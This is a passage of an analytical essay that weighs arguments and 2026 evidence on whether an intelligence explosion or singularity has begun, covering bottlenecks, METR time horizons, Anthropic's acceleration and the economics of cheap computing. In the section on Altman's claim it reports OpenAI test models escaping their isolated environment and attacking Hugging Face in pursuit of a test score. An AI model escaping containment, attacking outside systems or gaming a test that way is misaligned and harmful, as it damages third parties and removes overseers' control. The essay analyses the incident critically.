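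Thorstad is more persuasive about the evidence supporters have offered. Chalmers defended proportionality by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He wrote that a fairly small difference in design ability separated inventing a computer from inventing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, because some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but did not design a computer.

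Nick Bostrom makes a more detailed argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He says the speed at which intelligence grows equals design effort, which he calls optimization power, divided by recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. In one of his examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. This requires recalcitrance to halve whenever intelligence doubles. In the earlier equation, that means λ is 1 and β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find.

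Bostrom supported this argument by assuming that systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law rose about eighteenfold. He considers some of Bostrom's other reasons plausible improvements, such as training on more text, but says nobody has shown that they are large enough. The rest, he says, such as the possibility that a single clever insight will produce superintelligence, merely restate the hope they are meant to support.

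Thorstad is right that β is not zero, but he goes too far in concluding that the recalcitrance of hardware has risen. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as effort per unit, not per doubling, and the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. With Bostrom's historical claim corrected, his model still gives accelerating growth for hardware, though less extreme than he assumed. Thorstad's objection therefore depends on his separate claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

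### Bottlenecks in research

The steps that cannot be sped up limit how fast a whole process can become. If a company can speed up without limit the steps that take nine-tenths of the time, but cannot speed up the rest, the process gets at most ten times faster. Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would require every major part of AI research to speed up at once, including the mining, construction and power supply behind new hardware.

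A permanent bottleneck would prevent an explosion. Research would become up to ten times faster and then stop accelerating, while new ideas kept getting harder to find. If people could eventually remove the bottleneck, it would only delay the acceleration. One reader of Harris's summary thinks the objection is too broad, because it would also have ruled out superhuman chess programs, which exist. Another notes that AI companies can often work around a shortage, for example by using more computing to generate data when data run out. These replies apply better to software than to hardware, since more computing can't produce a power station.

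Software research has its own bottleneck, because researchers have to test their ideas on computers. Kevin Kelly similarly argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that inventing better minds takes experiments, data, and trial and error as well as hard thinking. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism".

How much this matters depends on whether extra researchers can make up for limited computing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another. Suppose a company gets 100 times as many researchers but no more computing, and the two are equally important at the start. If the elasticity is 2, its research output rises about 30-fold. If the elasticity is 0.5, output doesn't quite double, however many more researchers the company adds.

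*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the basic model, the two are substitutes, which favours an explosion. A second version accounts for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, which means that a realistic experiment needs more computing each year. In that version, computing and researchers are complements and the bottleneck is severe. Data on four companies over eleven years are not enough to settle which version is right.

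Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have also reduced the computing that each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run about twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same computers. They also argue that better methods could shorten training, which can take months for each new generation. This would keep the feedback going if researchers can learn enough about large systems from small experiments. If they can learn only from experiments at full scale, the computing shortage could prevent a software explosion, and further acceleration would have to wait for more chips.

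### Being intelligent and improving intelligence

Walsh predicted in 2016 that AI would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that runaway growth would follow. One of his reasons is that getting better at a task differs from getting better at learning. He noted that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech and objects without improving their own learning method, which people still had to refine. Humans, too, find it much easier to learn a language than to become better at learning in general.

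If Walsh is right, *R* does not rise with *A*, so there is no feedback to drive an explosion. This objection was strong when AI meant systems that recognised speech. It is weaker now that AI systems write programs, because people improve learning methods largely by writing and testing programs. AI companies already use such systems in their research, though the systems help with only part of the work.

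Walsh also sees no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point. Intelligence runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and people vary a good deal themselves. Saying that humans are special because they can design intelligence assumes what supporters have to prove, that humans are clever enough to start the process. He is right about that, but the argument for an explosion depends on AI becoming able to replace the people who do AI research, which could happen before or after it matches humans at everything else. His objection therefore affects the timing of an explosion more than its possibility.

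Kelly's deeper objection is that intelligence is not one quantity. A squirrel remembers where thousands of acorns are for years, which no person can do, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than any mathematician. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly therefore calls "smarter than humans" meaningless and expects many strange kinds of mind, none of them better than people at everything.

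Chalmers anticipated the objection that intelligence has no single scale, and restated his argument without relying on the concept of intelligence. The restated argument needs one ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and other abilities that improve along with it. If programs become better at writing programs, programming ability could explode. Another ability counts as improving even if the programs lack it themselves, as long as they can build systems that have it. Chalmers admits that nobody knows how many abilities would improve along with programming, but he finds it more plausible for science than for happiness.

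Kelly's objection therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion, but it suggests that one could be much narrower. A system could become superb at writing software and remain poor at judging what people need. Kelly's claim that a general-purpose mind cannot outperform specialised ones has held up less well. General language models now translate better than many programs built only for translation, though specialised chess programs are still far stronger at chess.

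### Limits and weak returns

Thorstad and Walsh both list physical limits on machines, such as the supply of energy and the speed of light. Walsh adds limits from mathematics. For a problem whose number of steps doubles with each extra item, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items in the same time. Some problems have no general method of solution, however fast the machine. But Walsh acknowledges that engineers rarely need perfect answers to the hardest cases. People have also designed working AI systems under the same mathematical limits.

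A limit on intelligence would eventually stop an explosion, but it would prevent one only if it lay close to the human level. Kelly asks why people could not already be at the maximum, and Walsh sees little reason to assume that the limit is far away. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the upper bound. A reader of Harris's summary argues that humans only recently became able to build intelligent machines, so they must be close to the least intelligent beings that could do so. This is a good reason to expect some room above the human level, but we can't infer from it how much. If software can become only ten times as efficient, for example, the process ends after little more than three doublings.

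Thorstad's remaining objection is that exponential growth in hardware has brought only linear gains on many tasks. Kurzweil once gave Kelly a surprisingly similar account, writing that AI advances by levels and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms.

This counts strongly against explosions that depend on better chips alone. It is less damaging to the software argument, which doesn't require each system to be twice as intelligent as the last. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many equally capable AI researchers, which is enough to double research effort. If each doubling of efficiency also raises ability by a step of the same size, and the doublings come faster and faster, the steps do too. Weak returns therefore don't stop the acceleration, but they limit how much ability it adds. Ten doublings would make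 the software about a thousand times as efficient but raise its ability by only ten steps.

Intelligence has no natural unit for measuring how large a step is. Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Chalmers concedes that his own argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another. Research speed is easier to interpret, because it shows whether the next improvement takes more or less time than the last.

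### Explosions outside the computer

Kelly's criticism of thinkism applies more strongly to medicine and physics than to software. A researcher can repeat a computer experiment as soon as a machine is free, but cells take days or years to respond to a treatment. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would still need a collider to discover new particles. Simulations help researchers choose promising experiments, but they are faster than reality only because they leave parts of it out.

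Kelly grants that AI would speed up science considerably and that he could be wrong about a singularity, whose probability he puts at "greater than zero". If his objection is right, AI software could still improve explosively, but instant cures and inventions would be unlikely. Even if AI software improved a thousandfold within a year, a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years would still take five years.

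## The claim in 2026 that the singularity has begun

Several people who run AI companies think the process Good and Vinge described has already started. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him saying on a podcast released on 25 July 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and data.

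Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, said in January 2026 that the singularity had begun and repeated it on 22 July. In November he used the word for a claimed 25-fold gain in the safety of Tesla's driving software, according to a news item that srmanuel (2026) copied to an internet forum in *Welcome to the Singularity*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more careful. In May he said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" and, as Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained*, described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal.

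Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, but The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he dismissed talk of a singularity as "made up". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the executives had defined the word. He is right that none gave a testable definition. Altman came closest, writing that the singularity "happens bit by bit" as wonders become routine, and that exponential progress follows "one smooth curve".

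That description makes the claim hard to refute. An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so it would have looked the same in 2016 as in 2026, with a steep climb ahead and a gentle slope behind.

### The claim under each definition

Marcus tried the claim against several older definitions. The easiest to reject is Kurzweil's merger of people with machines, which has not happened.

Another definition is a future that nobody can foresee. Altman's own essay counts against this one, since he predicts in it that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. He also forecast systems that "can figure out novel insights" in 2026 and possibly robots doing real-world tasks in 2027. The first forecast has held up well. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that lowered the limit on how fast the work of multiplying large matrices must grow with their size. Bauschard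 (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, reports that independent mathematicians have since written up the argument and extended it. If people can still make correct forecasts like this, they have not crossed a prediction horizon.

The attack on Hugging Face is the main evidence that AI has escaped human control. Shivam cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 separate actions over several days, during which the models changed tactics whenever a route was blocked. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman because of the attack. But the models were pursuing a goal people had set, a high score on a test, and OpenAI could still shut them down, as the analyst Brian Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Marcus adds that OpenAI ran the test without its ordinary safeguards. Software can also get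 out of control without being very intelligent, as in 1988, when a student's program spread across the early internet far more widely than he intended.

Marcus tests for superintelligence with a list of ten tasks from a bet he made about 18 months earlier, and he counts at most two that AI can do. He is judging his own bet, and he wrote before the autumn's mathematical results. The economics blog Noahpinion says that AGI or superintelligence "is certainly here", although "the world remains much the same". If that is right, superintelligence has arrived without the break in human history that supporters of the singularity idea also predicted.

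The remaining sense, the intelligence explosion, is the closest to Altman's argument. He described AI's help with AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code without people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubts that even Altman believes AI has passed the threshold, because in June 2026 Altman expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

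Altman's essay does suggest a standard. He wrote that progress would be quite different if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, which is a speed-up of 10 or 120 times.

### Automation, speed and acceleration

People citing evidence about self-improving AI often confuse how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and whether that improvement is accelerating. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that more AI participation in research does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement.

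Suppose three companies each test their best model every year on a scale where a five-point gain means the model can complete tasks twice as long. Suppose also that AI does the same share of the research at all three, and that this share is growing.

| Year | Research done by AI | Points gained, steady company | Points gained, company with one step up | Points gained, accelerating company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
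| 1 | 5% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 25% | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 50% | 10 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 75% | 10 | 20 | 34 |
| 5 | 90% | 10 | 20 | 51 |

At the steady company, automation replaces human work without speeding anything up, perhaps because the problems get harder just as fast. Task length still doubles every six months, so growth is exponential. At the company with one step up, the doubling time drops to three months and stays there. The doubling time keeps shrinking only at the accelerating company, where it falls from six months to a little over one.

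After three years, the company with one step up has gained 50 points and the accelerating company has gained 47.5. Someone who compared only the totals would conclude that the wrong company is having an intelligence explosion.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a measure of the first kind. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, a very fast rise in automation. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The figure corresponds to the second column of the table, which is the same for all three companies.

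### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit. METR records how long people take to do software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. It then fits a curve to estimate each system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

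In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. That is evidence of acceleration, though later estimates of the recent doubling time are closer to four months.

The most recent values are also the least certain. A test can only measure a system's limit if it includes tasks the system fails, and Opus 4.6 could do some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's interval for the Opus 4.6 horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached about 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, describes this as the upper edge of METR's range.

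The result also depends on how reliable a system has to be. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, about the same as older models.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, but that longer tasks get harder. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Systems made most of the easier gain between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the rapid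 growth in those years probably came from the way difficulty was measured, and the gains since then would be more impressive than they look.

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic, since a computer has to be able to score them and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. He also thinks METR's human testers were a small, biased sample of its own peers. These faults weaken the claim that a system can do "12 hours of work" more than they weaken the trend, because every system faced similar tasks.

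METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update whose full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Designing good tests is an ordinary part of AI research, so if AI can't do such work, people remain a bottleneck however fast it writes code.

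### A steady index and a doubling at Anthropic

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The pace has been steady since then, which looks like a single increase in speed rather than continuing acceleration. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the pace at 14 points a year since September 2024.

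The index could have risen this steadily without AI speeding up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Epoch AI's data that ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points. If compute grows 4.5-fold each year and better algorithms make it three times as effective each year, the index should rise by about 17 points a year, slightly more than it did. The two growth rates come mostly from data up to 2024, so this is only a rough check.

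METR, by contrast, estimates that scores inside Anthropic have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, which covered models that the company had not released. METR's staff examined unpublished data and interviewed employees from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its report on 5 November.

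METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. People used the models mainly as assistants, and AI rarely made fully independent contributions.

This is the strongest evidence so far for Altman's claim, because it concerns the rate of progress and comes from outside the company. But readers have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR's team partly disagreed about how to interpret the data. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going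 faster.

METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, it says, which would make the increase look bigger. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding can be true even if METR is right about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

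Catching up would explain how Anthropic could double its pace while the best score in the industry rose steadily. Epoch AI's figures also leave out unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably argue that Mythos was a single jump and the rate has otherwise not changed. But he argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models rule this out.

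In September, Anthropic had reported a more modest finding in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report that accompanied the model. The company found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI, although Zvi notes that it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The two results are closer than they seem. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. That is a large effect, but it is less than a doubling and far less than a decade's research in a year.

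We also can't tell from a single figure of 1.9 for the whole period whether the rate kept rising during it. The estimate in an earlier system card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. Continuing acceleration would produce an increase like this, but the difference is small compared with the margin of error.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

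Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs if the product of three quantities is above 1, a condition that resembles the one for λ and β.

One quantity is Eth and Davidson's *r*, the return to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. The second is how much AI's abilities improve as algorithms become more efficient, which they put at 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index each time efficiency grows about 2.7-fold. The third is how much research effort rises with each point. To meet the condition, it must rise by at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic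 would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain per point at no more than about 9 per cent. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, and engineers at the company reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. A gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points, gives about a fourfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true gain is probably lower. But they also think the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

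The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the model assumes, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold rises.

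METR's report on Anthropic contains a newer hint from informal polls in October. Employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, that gain would exceed the 15 per cent threshold unless the newer model was more than about four and a half points better. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and an engineer who writes code faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

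Even if an acceleration starts, it may not last, because of the bottlenecks that Thorstad pointed out. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the steps that AI can't improve slow it down. They also think an acceleration is more likely in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than in broader abilities.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 fit that expectation. Bauschard argues that the singularity has begun because AI is producing new knowledge, some of which helps to build better AI. His best example is matrix multiplication, since AI systems spend most of their computing on it. But the methods behind earlier records of this kind were too slow to use at any realistic size. The proof shows that AI can do remarkable mathematics, but so far it has not made AI cheaper to train. Bauschard notes that several of the other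 results have not been independently checked.

In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. The magazine Exame reported that some of its extrapolations, which the researchers called tentative, suggest that AI could by mid-2028 automate research projects that take months. This is a serious warning from people close to the research, but the decisive step it describes is still in the future. Reaching that level of automation would also not be enough to show that progress keeps accelerating.

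### Tests on real research

Naam mainly argues that success on tests exaggerates what AI can do at work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI completes the tasks their own staff give it. On Naam's reading, AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. An extrapolation from METR's tests and Epoch AI's index gives tasks 41 and 33 times as long.

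Some of this gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take generally skilled programmers. An expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. The gap also matters less than it seems, because exponential growth closes it quickly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at one doubling every four months.

The gap also seems to be widening, which is a more serious problem for the claim. Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the acceleration in test scores is not carrying over to the research that is supposed to sustain it. But his finding covers one company over four months, and he adjusted its figures himself to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Researchers may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, so the success rate could stay flat while the systems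 got better.

In July, METR ran a more controlled comparison of AI models and people, based on a contest in which volunteers train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement takes people about $2,500 worth of work. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on the same problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best were GPT-5.5, which gained about 1 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8, which gained about 1.5 per cent. The budget at which AI and people do equally well, which METR calls the expenditure horizon, was at most $3,300.

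Anthropic's results sound completely different. Shivam reports that in an internal test of speeding up training code, Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold improvement, compared with about fourfold for a skilled human. Mythos is a stronger model, but the difference is probably also due to the volunteers having found most of the easy improvements to their code before METR's test began. METR's test is more relevant to an intelligence explosion, which depends on AI continuing to find improvements after the easy ones are gone.

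### What would settle the question

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a criterion that fits this problem well. An AI system shows "recursive gain" if it helps build a new system that needs less work for the next similar-sized improvement, or that improves more on the same budget. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one system to the next.

Anthropic's index offers a practical test. It would be strong evidence of an intelligence explosion if the company's rate of progress doubled again by October 2027, to almost four times the old rate, while staff, computing and spending grew no faster than before. If the rate stays near 1.9 times the old one, the company has had a single large speed-up. If it falls back, the speed-up in 2026 was temporary. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, though it said it was not confident of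 this.

The time between generations also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite, and that infinite growth requires the time for one round of improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero. According to figures Shivam cites, the time between Anthropic's leading models fell from 444 days to 186, then 73, then an average of about 60 during 2026. Release dates depend partly on marketing, but the recent gaps have shrunk much less than the earlier ones.

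McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. It would be most useful if it reported how much staff, computing and money went into each generation of models. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether each model is making the next one easier to build.

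## Whether cheaper computing transforms the whole economy

Even if AI companies improve their models faster and faster, most people would notice only if the gains reached the rest of the economy. Kurzweil assumed they would, although the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* observes that in *The Singularity Is Near* he was reluctant to turn his ideas into forecasts of economic growth. In his review of the book, John Quiggin argued that whether the gains would spread depends on how much more computing people buy as it gets cheaper.

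### Fast computers and slow ships

Quiggin (2005) reports in *Singularity draft review* that his copy of the book under review took six weeks to arrive from its American publisher, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a delivery by steamship. Over the same century, the telegraph had given way to an internet connection that could deliver shelves of books in minutes. He adds that the average American spent more time driving to work and the shops than a generation earlier, often at lower speeds.

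One of his readers blamed the delay on publishing contracts and pointed out that shops in the eastern United States sold fresh apples from New Zealand. Moving goods has indeed become much cheaper, but not much faster, and airliners today fly no faster than the jets of 1960.

A reader anywhere can now buy Kurzweil's book as a file and open it within a minute. Computing has taken over some of the work of carrying books by ship, though ships are no faster. Quiggin thought the economic effect of cheap computing depended on how often this happens. If computers mostly kept doing what they already do, at almost no cost, they would add less and less to growth. But if they took over one activity after another, as they had with photography and music, each activity would then improve at the pace of Moore's law.

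### What people spend when the price halves

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much computing when its price halves, so their spending stays the same. At 0.5, they buy 1.41 times as much, and spending falls by 29 per cent. At 1.5, they buy 2.83 times as much, and spending rises by 41 per cent. The effect compounds each time the price halves.

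| Elasticity | Spending after one halving | After five | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 5.7 | 32 |

If the price of computing halves every two years, it halves ten times in twenty years. If computing starts at 1 per cent of all spending and spending on everything else stays the same, its share after those twenty years is about 24 per cent with an elasticity of 1.5 and 0.03 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5.

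Progress in an industry adds to economic growth roughly in proportion to the industry's share of spending. If a dollar buys 41 per cent more computing every year, that adds about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth when computing is 1 per cent of the economy, and about 10 points when it is 24 per cent. If computing's share fell to 0.03 per cent, the same progress would add almost nothing.

Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because growth continues at its usual 3 per cent or so only if the elasticity stays very close to 1. In 2005 he put the elasticity slightly above 1. A reader thought it had to be higher, since computers had spread from a few government machines in the 1940s to cars and phones. The number of computers is weak evidence about spending, because each one also became far cheaper. When Quiggin reposted the review in November 2026, he wrote that computing's share of the economy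 had stayed broadly constant for decades.

He also suggested a reason why the elasticity might stay near 1. In weather forecasting, each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much computing as the last. Suppose the benefit of using a quantity *q* of computing is *B* ln *q*, where *B* is a constant, so that every doubling of *q* adds the same benefit. One more unit is then worth *B/q*, and people keep buying until that equals the price *p*, so *pq = B*. Total spending is *B* whatever the price, so the elasticity is exactly 1.

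Language models behave a little like this, since each tenfold increase in computing lowers their prediction error by roughly the same percentage. But equal gains in accuracy need not be equally valuable. One small gain might turn a system that needs constant checking into one that can replace a worker, and demand would then jump. An elasticity near 1 over the past forty years is decent evidence about the next five years, but weaker evidence about what would happen after such a change.

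### AI prices and revenues in 2025 and 2026

AI companies charge business customers by the token, a fragment of a word. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

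OpenAI's annualised revenue nevertheless grew from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, as reported by Sherwood News. If the price of a given quality of AI fell tenfold over that period, this growth implies a price elasticity of demand of about 1.5, or about 1.3 if the price fell fiftyfold. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the company's revenue near $70 billion a year.

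These are not proper estimates of elasticity, because the models improved and sales would probably have grown even at a constant price. Many customers also pay for the newest model instead of buying last year's quality cheaply. Some prices may have been too low to last. *Portents Of Doom* (2026) argues that AI companies had inflated demand with subsidies they could no longer afford.

Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, lists a growing price war among four signs that the AI boom had peaked by April. A price war reduces an industry's total revenue if the elasticity of demand is below 1 and increases it if the elasticity is above 1. Reported revenues have kept rising since April, which counts against Storm's timing. But he also worried about costs, and companies can lose money even while their revenues rise.

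Even $70 billion of AI revenue is only about 0.2 per cent of American output of nearly $32 trillion, and some of it comes from customers abroad. Investors are betting on much more. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77 per cent. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate what such investment would imply. In their scenarios, AI makes up between 8 and 39 per cent of the economy by 2030 and adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to total growth by then. According to *Portents Of Doom*, SpaceX estimated the market for AI business applications alone at $22.7 trillion, about 70 per cent of American output. Such figures reflect what companies expect or hope for, and companies have overinvested before, for example in railways and fibre-optic cable.

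In his new introduction, Quiggin asks whether demand will grow fast enough to produce the revenue that data centre owners expect. If superintelligent agents arrive, he thinks AI could take over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform a few fields such as coding and mathematics and leave most others largely unaffected. He considers the second outcome "a bit more plausible" at present, and links to a chart of spending on tokens levelling off, but says nobody can be sure. In that second outcome, investors would lose most of their money and AI would not become a large part of the economy, but society would still gain a great deal because customers would benefit from low prices.

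### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for signs of a singularity in American economic data. He defines a singularity as growth of more than 20 per cent a year (Nordhaus 2017, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a draft of his 2021 article).

Nordhaus began with demand, using 89 categories of consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest also tended to lose a little of their share of spending, so demand was inelastic on the whole. This slowed growth, but only by about 0.1 percentage points a year. But the share spent on information goods and services rose while their prices fell, although he found no consistent statistical pattern. So his results don't contradict Quiggin's view that the elasticity for computing was slightly above 1.

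Nordhaus adds that demand alone can't produce a singularity, because the economy could grow no faster than its fastest-growing industry. Growth can keep accelerating only if computers and software can readily replace labour in production, with an elasticity of substitution that stays above 1. In his simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers is constant and capital becomes 10 per cent more productive every year. The machines produce output, which pays for more machines, and growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

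The model implies several things that economists can look for in advance.

| Test | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can capital readily replace labour? | Elasticity of substitution close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth speeding up? | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
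| Is capital growing faster and faster relative to output? | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Do official figures miss a boom in productivity? | No general surge in industries that use information technology | Negative |

Nordhaus projected the trends behind the two positive tests into the future. In his simulation, growth takes off when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. Capital would reach that share around 2100 at the recent pace, and information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

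These dates are weak because they come from extending a steady trend, whereas the theory predicts acceleration. If AI makes machines much better at replacing workers, the elasticity of substitution itself will change, and we can't predict that change from earlier data. The tests are good evidence that no economic singularity had begun by 2014, but they are little help in predicting when one might begin.

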